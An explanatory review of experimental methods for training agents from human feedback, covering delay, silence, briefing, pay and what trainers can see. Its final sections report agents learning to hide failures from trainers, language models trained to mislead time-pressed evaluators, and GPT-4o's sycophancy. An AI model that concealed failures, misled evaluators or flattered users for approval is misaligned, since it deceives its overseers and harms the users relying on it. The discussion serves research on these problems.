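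An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent actions. An action taken k steps ago has weight λᵏ, where λ is between 0 and 1, and each press assigns credit to past actions in proportion to their weights. The most recent action always gets the most credit, even though the trainer has had no time to react to it. The table shows how much credit each action gets when steps last 100 milliseconds and the press comes at the end of a step.

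| Method | Steps in the last 0.2 s | Steps 0.2 to 0.8 s ago | Older steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even density, 0.2 to 0.8 s | 0% | 100%, over six steps | 0% |
| Fixed shift, d = 5 | 0% | 100%, on one step | 0% |
| Trace, λ = 0.9 | 19% | 38% | 43% |
| Trace, λ = 0.8 | 36% | 47% | 17% |
| Trace, λ = 0.8, after a shift of two steps | 0% | 74% | 26% |

No value of λ puts more than about 47% of the credit in the right range unless the software shifts the trace. Real-time COACH, the version of COACH for fast-moving robots, therefore combines a shift with a trace. A trace makes more sense when the trainer judges a whole stretch of behaviour, because earlier actions should then share the credit.

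An error in the assumed delay does less harm to a continuous rating, such as one from a mouse hovering over a scale, than to separate key presses. The software can shift the whole record of ratings back by a constant delay. If that delay is wrong by 0.3 seconds, only the steps near each change in rating get the wrong value. For a trainer who changes the rating every three seconds, that is about 10% of the steps. If steps last 100 milliseconds, the same error could assign every key press to the wrong step.

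The simplest solution is to pause after each action until the trainer has had time to respond, as Cederborg and colleagues did with Pac-Man. The feedback then belongs to the action just taken. Knox and Stone warn that slowing a simulation can change the character of the task, and a real helicopter can't be paused in mid-air while a trainer judges it. Slower tasks may not need the pause. In Knox and Stone's work on Tetris, each step placed a whole piece and the agent made less than one placement a second, so trainers could judge individual placements without any credit assignment.

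### When the software ignores the delay

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the algorithm treats late feedback as immediate. The experiments used simulated teachers in two grid games, in which the agent either had to find the exit of a maze or drive a taxi to collect and deliver a passenger. The teacher gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer to its current destination and −1 otherwise. In the runs with delay, 30% of the signals arrived at once, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. An algorithm that ignored the delay therefore credited 70% of the signals to the wrong move.

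The researchers compared four algorithms. The first was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns action values (Q) from the game's own reward. The second used the same network but added the teacher's feedback to that reward as it arrived. The third learned only from feedback, using TAMER with a deep neural network as Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Deep TAMER*. The fourth, DQN-TAMER, learned the action values and the feedback predictions separately. It chose the action with the highest weighted sum of the two and gradually reduced the weight of the feedback.

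In the maze, adding feedback to the reward helped the network learn when the feedback was immediate. When the feedback was delayed, the network did about as well as one that received none. Arakawa and colleagues say that ignoring the delay can make feedback harmful, but the maze results show only a loss of benefit.

DQN-TAMER performed best even though it wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. This suggests that an approximate delay distribution may be good enough. But DQN-TAMER also had a separate model of the feedback and could fall back on the game's reward, so it's unclear how much of its success came from handling the delay. The comparison between immediate and late feedback for the second algorithm shows the effect of delay more clearly, because only the delay changed. The size of this effect may not carry over to people, whose delays can depend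 on how hard an action is to judge.

### Choosing how fast the agent acts

An experimenter can also reduce the problem by making the agent slower. Peng and colleagues studied this with 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who used reward and punishment to teach a virtual dog commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". One dog took a step every 0.5 seconds and another every 2 seconds. A third adjusted its speed to how certain the algorithm was about the next action. The fourth condition used this third dog but also told workers why its speed changed. Each worker trained two dogs, under two randomly chosen conditions, in the same three simulated homes.

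The adaptive dog's uncertainty was the entropy of its action choice:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the probability that action a is the best one. The time per step, in seconds, was

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + exp(−10(H − 0.5))).

When the algorithm was certain (H = 0), the step took 0.51 seconds. It took 0.72 seconds when two actions had probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 1.81 seconds when they had even odds. Trainers therefore had the most time when their feedback could help the dog most.

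Peng and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people successfully trained the fast, slow and adaptive dogs. The adaptive dog learned in significantly less time than the slow dog, with a similar number of actions. Compared with the fast dog, it needed significantly fewer actions and did not take significantly longer. It received about as much feedback as the fast dog despite taking fewer actions.

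Trainers responded to a larger share of the adaptive dog's slow steps than of its fast ones. The extra time may not be the reason, because the dog slowed down when it was uncertain and may have made more mistakes then. In a pilot study that avoided this confound by keeping each dog's speed constant, slower dogs received more feedback and learned in fewer actions, although training took longer.

Part of the advantage of slow steps may come from clearer credit assignment. Peng and colleagues chose 0.5 seconds as the fastest speed because they thought it would generally give people time to respond. But the shortest of Hockley's average response times was 0.54 seconds, so an average response to one step of the fast dog would arrive during the next step. A response to the slow dog would nearly always arrive during the step it was about. Peng and colleagues didn't separate this effect from that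 of receiving more feedback.

Varying the dog's speed also has a drawback for participants. Of those who preferred one kind of dog, 73% chose the constant-speed dog, mostly because they found its behaviour easier to predict or control.

Differences in agent speed can confound a comparison of algorithms. If one agent moves faster than another, its trainer has less time to judge each action, and it is harder to tell which action the trainer meant. For an agent that adds up future reward, changing the speed also changes how much the discount factor γ reduces reward per second. Knox and Stone point out that with γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds, a reward one second away counts for only about 13% of its value. With the same γ and Kermitbot's 800-millisecond steps, it counts for almost 99%. An experimenter who halves the step length should replace γ with its square root to keep the discount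 per second the same, so 0.99 becomes about 0.995.

### Letting participants decide when to respond

In the designs described so far, the trainer decides when to give feedback. The software can instead ask for it, which guarantees regular feedback and lets the experimenter choose when it is given. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in virtual reality. Participants stood in a simulated workshop and sorted objects by colour while a humanoid robot brought them crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt. Its path crossed those of two other robots, and it stopped whenever it came within a metre of anyone.

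Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" in a feedback window by giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group could open the window whenever they wanted by pressing a button on the controller. For the other group, the window opened after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes. Afterwards, participants completed questionnaires about how safe and in control they had felt and how demanding the work had been.

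The researchers recruited people from their institute's two sites in Germany and assigned them to the groups at random. Of the 48 who finished, they excluded four who had given no feedback. This left 44 people, 23 who volunteered feedback and 21 who responded to prompts.

| Result | Volunteered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Signals per participant | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Share that were positive | 0.78 | 0.93 |

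Prompting produced 76% more feedback, with no clear difference in how demanding participants found the session or how long they spent on each answer. But the extra feedback was nearly all positive. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1.2 negative signals per person in the volunteer group and 0.6 in the prompted group, so volunteers gave about twice as much of the feedback a robot would need to learn what to avoid.

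Volunteered feedback was also more closely related to how safe people said they had felt. In the model, an increase of one unit on the normalised safety scale multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9 among participants who volunteered feedback and by about 1.07 among those who were prompted. The difference between these two effects was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so the data support a difference but leave its size very uncertain.

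The evidence on physical danger is weaker. For each answer, Coroiu and colleagues calculated how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before the feedback window opened. In the fitted model, a greater threat to the participant was associated with slightly fewer thumbs-up in the prompted group, with no such decrease among volunteers. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35, which includes zero. The researchers suggest that volunteered feedback was more sensitive to such threats, but the estimate is in the opposite direction.

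The prompts differed from volunteered feedback in timing as well as in who started it. They always came as the robot completed a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve, and a near miss could have happened much earlier. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the wording may have discouraged complaints. Because the safety stop prevented collisions, participants could reasonably say the distance had been "sufficient" even if the robot had made them uneasy. Prompting each person at moments when someone in the volunteer group had chosen to respond would separate the effect of being asked from the effect of bad timing.

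The exclusions and the questionnaire could also have affected the comparison. People can more easily stay silent for a whole session when nobody prompts them, so excluding silent participants may have removed contented people mainly from the volunteer group. People who chose to complain may also have remembered their complaints when they later rated their safety, which would strengthen the link between complaints and safety ratings.

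The robot did not learn from any of this feedback. The game engine's navigation software controlled it throughout, so participants never saw their answers change its behaviour. The study gives some reason to let people choose when to respond, but it doesn't show that a robot trained on volunteered feedback would behave more safely than one trained on the larger set of prompted answers.

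## Briefing participants and interpreting their silence

Participants in the virtual workshop only had to answer one question about the robot, but trainers who use keys need a longer briefing. The experimenter has to tell them whether the agent is learning, what each key means and when to press it, and perhaps how the software will treat a move that gets no response.

### Telling people that the agent is learning

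In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested whether it matters if people know they are teaching. Fifty-seven students watched TAMER agents play Tetris, pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The researchers told 27 of them that the agent was learning from their feedback. They told the other 30 that they were critiquing a recording, although these agents were learning too.

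The teachers and the critics did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how many lines their agents cleared per game. Some of the researchers had expected the teachers to give less feedback once the agent played reasonably well, and others had expected them to pay more attention than the critics.

A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured "no effect" by 4.67 to 1 for feedback frequency and 4.28 to 1 for final performance. The ratios depend on the effect sizes assumed under the rival hypothesis. The researchers used the default setting, which assumes that any effect has a 50% chance of being larger than one standard deviation, so the experiment is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

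For a task like Tetris, then, experimenters have little reason to deceive trainers about their role. The result also gives some support to studies in which people grade recordings, but only on the effect of what people believe about their role, because the critics' agents improved in response to feedback and a recording can't.

People do change their behavior in some settings when they know an AI will learn from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which a player accepts or rejects a proposed split of some money. They told some players that their choices would train an AI. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, these players were consistently more likely to seek a fair share, even at a cost to themselves, and the change persisted. Each of the five experiments had roughly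 200 to 300 participants, enough to detect smaller effects than the Tetris study could.

The tasks also differ, because teachers and critics can agree on what makes a good Tetris move, whereas people may want an AI to be fairer than they would otherwise be themselves. The briefing therefore probably matters more when people's feedback reflects their values, such as how considerate they think a robot should be. Because the change persisted, using the same people first in a training condition and then in a comparison condition would also be risky.

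Instructions about when to give feedback may affect how much people give. In the Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In their next experiment, on agents that misbehave when feedback drops off, they told people to press "if you feel it is necessary" to reward or punish. They hoped for less feedback and got it, even from trainers whose agents behaved normally. But they did not randomly assign people to a wording, so other differences between the groups in the two experiments could have contributed. The new wording also makes silence harder to interpret, because a trainer may approve of a move and still see no need to reward it.

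### Telling people what silence will mean

Policy Shaping, in its basic form, learns nothing from silence. Its formula turns the positive and negative signals for an action into a probability that the action is good, and an action without feedback stays at 0.5. The agent multiplies this by the probability of choosing the action based on its own trial-and-error learning, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a Pac-Man agent is equally likely to choose any of four moves and a teacher approves one of them twice, the probability that the move is good rises to 0.84, and the chance of choosing it rises from 25% to 36%.

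Cederborg and colleagues used this algorithm to test whether instructions can give silence a meaning. Their 26 volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes and graded one practice video, which the researchers discarded. The volunteers then graded two videos on different boards, using one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". They received no instruction about silence.

Next, the researchers divided the volunteers into two groups of 13, keeping the groups as similar as possible in playing skill, amount of feedback and share of positive feedback. They told one group that silence would mean Pac-Man had made no mistake, and asked them to press "bad" whenever it could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had taken the best action. They told the other group that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and asked them to press "correct" for reasonably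 good moves and "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then graded mirror images of the same two videos, so they judged equivalent moves in games that looked new.

The researchers measured feedback quality by a learning agent's average score over 1,000 games. The agent gained 500 points for winning and lost 500 for dying, with small rewards for food and a small penalty for each step.

| Feedback given to the agent | Board 2 | Board 3 |
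|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| From a simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| From people, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| From people told that silence means no mistake | 447 | 371 |
| From people told that silence means Pac-Man could do better | 459 | 410 |

People's feedback was more useful than that of the simulated teacher, which followed one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as mistakes. But telling people that silence meant "no mistake" removed most of this advantage. The instruction may have discouraged people from pressing "correct", and the algorithm counted only key presses. This explanation is more likely than practice or fatigue, because the other group also received its special instructions last and scored almost as well as before.

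The size of the drop is less certain than it appears. Cederborg and colleagues give a margin of about 5 points for each special-instruction group on board 3, but they calculated it from 390 training runs that used feedback from only 13 people. If all the variation came from differences between people, the margin would be about 29 points.

The researchers also trained agents that counted silence as approval or disapproval. Counting it as approval worked better, even when the volunteers had learned beforehand that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better. People may naturally stay silent when they approve, but the result could also reflect the recorded moves, which Cederborg and colleagues point out were better than random. When they labelled every recorded move as good, the agent did significantly better than when they labelled every move as bad, although neither set of labels contained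 any human judgement.

The formula shows how this could produce the result. If an agent has no preference among four moves, counting one silence as approval raises its chance of choosing the recorded move from 25% to 32%, while counting it as disapproval lowers that chance to 17%. Treating silence as approval therefore makes the agent imitate the experimenters who played the recorded games, whatever the volunteers meant by it.

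A fairer test would label a random 30% of the moves as good, to match how often people stayed silent, and check whether the real silences train a better agent than the random labels do. Until someone runs that test, the finding is weak evidence about what people mean by silence. It also may not apply to live training, because an untrained agent makes many poor moves, and counting silence as approval would reinforce them.

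### Working out what each trainer means by silence

Different trainers may use silence differently. It indicates disapproval if a trainer rewards good moves and ignores bad ones, but approval if the trainer only punishes. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), argue that recording silence as 0 leaves its meaning unclear. A 0 suggests that the agent should keep its choice because it is better than −1, but also that it should try something else because it is worse than +1.

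Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), built this idea into an algorithm called SABL, short for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. It describes a trainer with three probabilities. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent after a move that seems correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after a move that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. These determine how likely each response is:

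| Response | If the move was correct | If the move was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

After each response, SABL multiplies each action's probability of being the correct one by the matching entry, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose an agent chooses among four directions that are equally likely to be correct, and the trainer's error rate is ε = 0.05. The agent goes left and the trainer does nothing. If this trainer mostly gives rewards (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9), silence has a probability of 0.14 after a correct move and 0.86 after a wrong one, so the probability that left is correct falls from 25% to about 5%. If the trainer mostly punishes (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1), the probability that left is correct rises to 67%, and if the trainer rewards and punishes equally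 readily, it stays at 25%. An explicit reward would raise it to 86% in all three cases.

The experimenter rarely knows μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance, so a second version, I-SABL, infers them. It starts with a guess at the correct action for each situation and works out which values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would explain the trainer's responses. It uses these to improve the guess, and repeats the process until the guess stops changing. In each situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

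α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences,

where the counts refer to that action. The weight α is positive, assuming that trainers are right more often than wrong. The weight β is negative if the trainer seems to stay silent mainly after wrong moves, and positive if silence seems to follow correct ones.

Loftin and colleagues tested both versions with people who trained a virtual dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. In the first study, 71 people trained at least one dog until they chose to stop. Dogs using SABL learned the correct response to all 12 places in 53% of sessions. Two other algorithms treated feedback as numerical reward, one ignoring silence and the other counting it as zero, and their dogs learned all 12 responses in 17% and 19% of sessions.

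That result is little evidence about silence, because SABL assumed that trainers rewarded and punished equally readily, so it too learned nothing from silence. Its advantage must have come from how it used explicit feedback. For example, it used only the last signal for each move, which let trainers correct slips, while the numerical algorithms added up all the signals.

The second study is more informative because both algorithms interpreted explicit feedback in the same way. Twenty-six people completed at least one session. Their dogs learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions with I-SABL, compared with 23% with SABL. The two algorithms learned the first three quarters of the responses about equally fast, and I-SABL moved ahead only later. This is expected, because I-SABL must learn some correct actions before it can infer what the trainer's silence means.

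Nearly all the people in that study had experience training dogs, and they mostly gave rewards. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) classified 227 sessions from the two studies. Trainers mostly rewarded in 125, used both signals in 93, mostly punished in 6 and rarely responded in 3. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used both signals more often, in 86% of the analysed sessions across three tasks with several kinds of agent. Silence from trainers who use both signals carries less information, so inferring its meaning would probably help less.

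Inferring the meaning of silence should do little harm. When a simulated trainer used both signals, I-SABL identified the intended behaviour in a grid world after an average of 44 steps and SABL after 47. When the simulated trainer mostly rewarded, I-SABL needed 69 steps and a version of SABL that ignored silence needed 153. A version that wrongly assumed the trainer mostly punished failed in most runs. An experimenter who can't infer the meaning of silence should therefore ignore it rather than guess. However, these simulated trainers followed the model exactly, which real trainers don't. In about 15% of sessions in the first study, people's strategies changed between the first and second half, which I-SABL doesn't allow for.

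### Teaching people how to judge

Instructions can also tell people what to base their judgements on. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's comparisons closer to the formula the learning algorithm assumes. Participants compared pairs of short clips of a van making a delivery on a grid. Each move scored −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, reaching the destination scored +50, and hitting a sheep scored −50. The researchers taught these values to every participant and could therefore calculate which clip each formula favoured.

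The usual formula for comparisons scores a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. An alternative uses regret, which measures how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the return that the best policy would achieve from a given state. Suppose V\* = 42 at the start. In clip A, the van drives three cells away from its destination on ordinary road, for a partial return of −3, and V\* falls to 39. In clip B, it crosses three brick cells towards the destination, for a partial return of −6, and V\* rises to 48. Partial return favours A. But A has a regret of 42 − 36 = 6 and B has a regret of 42 − 42 = 0, so regret favours B.

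The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one formula or the other, each time with a control group for comparison.

| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule, then test on the same kind of task | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule, then test on a different task | 10 | Yes | No |
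| Change the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

People used the displayed numbers without being told to. But software can calculate these numbers only if it already has the reward function, and then there is no need to learn it from people. Teaching is more practical. Each trained group learned to calculate its quantity, saw a worked example and practised on pairs that the researchers marked right or wrong. These groups also saw a different question from the control group. For example, people taught about partial return had to say which path had the highest "score so far". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of a question that asks for the answer directly.

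The question experiment changed only the wording. It asked the control group to choose the path they preferred, and the others to choose the one with "better immediate outcomes" or the one that reflected "better decision-making". The effects were small, and the researchers kept only 27 of 60 recruits after checking comprehension and attention. In a version where tunnels sent the van to random places, a question meant to steer people towards a third formula significantly shifted their answers towards regret instead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also found uneven effects in a small survey about language models. Two pairs of prompts with equivalent wording shifted ratings by 17.7 points on average, but only one shift was significant. Experimenters should pilot their wording, because they can't reliably predict how it will affect answers.

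Closer agreement with a formula usually led to better reward functions, but not always. After the lessons on partial return, people's answers fitted that formula much better, yet the reward functions learned from them did worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the formula itself, which can leave the reward function underdetermined. Steering people towards a formula doesn't help if the formula is a poor way to learn what they want.

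### When training replaces people's own judgement

The delivery task had right answers under each rule because the researchers supplied the rewards. Teaching people to consider where the van ends up can help them express a goal they already have. But if a study is meant to find out what people want from a robot, marking their preferences right or wrong replaces their view with the experimenter's.

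The two rules in the delivery study illustrate the difference. Afterwards, people rated how often they had agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People without special training already tended to judge by regret, so the regret lessons mostly reinforced what they would have done anyway. The partial return lessons told people not to choose a path because it looked promising for the future, and they complied, although many apparently had reservations.

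Asking participants whether they agree is a useful check, but sincere agreement doesn't prove that the view came from them. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people who compared outputs for language-model training did not notice that the experimenters had swapped their preferences. Someone who can accept a choice they didn't make as their own might also come to endorse a rule they have just learned.

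A stronger check is to keep an untrained group and compare both groups' answers on clips where the taught rule and ordinary judgement disagree. If training only makes answers more consistent, the majority in each group should still favour the same clips. If the majorities favour different clips, training has changed what people are expressing, and the experimenter needs a reason to prefer the trained group's answers.

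### Practice rounds

Practice reduces errors that don't reflect participants' preferences. Among the volunteers who trained the virtual dog, about 8.5% of explicit signals were wrong, and one person reported repeatedly hitting the wrong buttons at first. Loftin and colleagues suggest a clearer interface and more practice. Playing the game first, as the Pac-Man volunteers did, also helps people recognise a good move.

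Marking practice answers is fine when the correct answer is beyond dispute, such as which key means approval or whether the van hit a sheep. *From Weights to Words* (2026), a study of preferences about moral dilemmas and films, used five practice trials, each about a single dimension, with immediate feedback on correctness. Participants should practise without marks on questions where people can reasonably disagree.

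Practice material should also differ from that in the main session, so that people don't repeat answers they have learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the main map out of the marked practice pairs. But long lessons have drawbacks. Participants took about half as long when they did not have to learn a rule. Those who learned about regret and then had to learn a second task found it harder to focus than those who had learned about partial return. This may explain why the lessons on regret had no clear effect on participants' answers.

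### Paying for results

Many experimenters offer a bonus to encourage effort. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 97 papers on people making decisions with AI, found that performance bonuses were the most common kind. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for correct ratings did not raise raters' overall accuracy, although it seemed to help on harder examples.

*Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (2022) reports a more encouraging result from workers who gave commands to an agent. When the researchers lowered the base pay and added a bonus for the quality of the interaction, nearly all workers reached the top quality band, up from about two thirds in the previous experiment. Workers could also see their expected bonus after every command, so the money may not explain the whole improvement.

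A bonus tied to the agent's performance is riskier, because the trainer only partly controls that performance. The paid workers who trained the virtual dog received a base payment of $0.25, plus a bonus of at least $0.25 if the dog reached 90% accuracy. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased how people gave feedback. These workers used both rewards and punishments far more often than the volunteers had, but they also came from a different population. Raising the bonus from $0.25 to $0.75 made little difference (workers used both signals in 85% and 88% of sessions, respectively), but that doesn't show what they would have done without a bonus.

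Such a bonus can also confound a comparison of algorithms. Trainers with a slow learner can expect to earn less for the same effort, so they may give up or change how they teach. A bonus also leads people to treat the experimenter's score as the goal, which suits a study of whether people can teach a fixed task but not a study of what they choose to teach. The museum visitors who taught Mario to pick up mushrooms, which earned no points, might not have done so if they had been paid by score. Paying for time avoids this problem, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid about $15 an hour.

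## What participants can see and how long they have to judge

Clear instructions and fair pay can make trainers careful, but even careful trainers can judge only what they see. If some failures look like successes, trainers reward them, and the agent learns to produce more of them. This can happen without the agent having any concept of deception, as long as hidden failures earn more reward than visible ones.

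### Rewarding what looks right

Suppose a robot arm has to stand a cup on a shelf while a trainer watches from one side. The trainer gives +1 when the cup seems to be standing and −1 when it has visibly fallen. A careful policy keeps the cup in view, but a careless one often blocks the trainer's view with the arm, and in 30% of trials the trainer mistakes a fallen cup for a standing one.

| | Careful policy | Careless policy |
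|---|---|---|
| Cup stands | 70% | 50% |
| Cup falls in view | 30% | 20% |
| Cup falls unseen | 0% | 30% |
| Average human reward | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average reward if the trainer saw everything | 0.4 | 0 |

The careless policy receives 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6 per trial, so training favors it even though it fails more often. Collecting more feedback doesn't help, because the error always goes in the same direction. Hiding a failure raises the reward as much as preventing it, since both turn a −1 into a +1. If hiding is easier to learn, the agent will probably learn that first.

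Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general case for people who compare recordings. Let G(s) be the true return of a sequence of events s, and O(s) what the person sees of it. The person considers every sequence s′ that could have looked like this and gives each a probability B(s′ | O(s)). They then judge the behaviour by its expected return,

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

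Standard training maximises the average of G_obs instead of G. In the cup example, a trainer who trusts appearances assigns G_obs = 1 both to a standing cup and to one that fell unseen. The trainer could correct for this only by knowing the policy. Under the careless policy, 50 of every 80 trials that look successful really are, so a trainer who knew this would expect an average return of 0.25 from trials that look successful. The policy's average would then be 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 0, which is its true value. Lang and colleagues call this degree of knowledge unrealistic.

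They also prove that a policy that looks best to the person but isn't must have at least one of two faults. It may cause the person to overestimate its performance more than the best policy would, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice real performance to keep the person from underestimating it, which they call overjustification. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a person whose choices follow the standard formula, so it describes which policies training favours, not how often real agents learn them.

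In their examples, an agent installs software while a person reads the log. If the person takes a missing error message as a good sign, the agent learns to suppress error messages. If the person distrusts a silent log, the agent learns to print long reports that the person would rather not read. Telling trainers to be suspicious can therefore replace one fault with the other.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of a camera view misleading real evaluators. People compared pairs of video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. OpenAI presented the case as an illustration and did not report how often it occurred.

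### Approving wrong answers under time pressure

People can also miss a visible failure if they don't have time to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people approved a language model's wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning.

The reading task had 35 evaluators recruited through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each evaluator saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so reading one in full would have required more than 1,200 words a minute. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their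 own test cases.

The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Nobody saw the same question twice. To compare the versions fairly, the researchers calculated how often evaluators approved wrong answers using only the questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 per comparison.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
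|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lower effort doesn't explain the result. Nor do a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained.

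The trained reading model became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more likely to pass an evaluator's tests. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being correct, accuracy improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This is evidence that the imperfect reward caused most of the problem.

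However, Wen and colleagues trained the model with automatic rewards, and the evaluators only judged the results. A live trainer might notice a recurring trick and become more sceptical, or might have personal blind spots that the agent could learn to exploit. The researchers also gave everyone on a task the same time limit, so they did not test whether more time would have prevented the errors.

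A more serious objection concerns the training procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the passages given to the language model so short that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. On those passages, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

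Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the chatbot-preference reward, full passages and a newer language model, along with some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed around 50% in the original setup. They then restored the missing-text problems but kept the newer model. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but the original model or another part of the setup must have contributed to the decline.

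Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was an intended part of a realistic design, although their paper doesn't mention it. The critics tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but dispute how much misleading behavior an ordinary training procedure would produce. The measured rise in approval still shows that people can become worse at judging a model after it is trained. But the size of the rise is a poor guide to what would happen if the reward model had the evidence it needed.

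### Thumbs-up signals outside the laboratory

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please the user. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified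 the shift towards sycophancy.

OpenAI did not attribute the whole problem to the ratings, and its account includes no comparison between models trained with and without them. It also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The case is therefore an example of human ratings contributing to a fault, but we can't tell from it how much they contributed.

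OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users could read the whole reply, unlike the evaluators who couldn't see behind the robot hand, but they couldn't yet know how following the advice would turn out. For example, someone about to quit a job who gives a thumbs-up to an encouraging reply is rating how it feels that day.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and measured their reactions, partly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. If an experimenter trains and evaluates an agent with the same kind of judgement, a bias in that judgement will make the agent look successful.

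### Showing participants the score

A display can also reveal too much. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) tested a method that starts from a rough reward function and learns a correction from people's preferences. Five volunteers compared pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The screen showed each clip's total coded reward above it. The researchers asked volunteers to avoid ties and intended the number as a tiebreaker for difficult pairs.

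Some of the labels may therefore be copies of the coded reward. Suppose a volunteer can't decide between the clips in 100 of the 400 comparisons. If they followed the displayed number, all 100 labels would match the coded reward, compared with about 50 if they guessed. The roughly 50 extra matches wouldn't come from the volunteer's own judgement of the behaviour.

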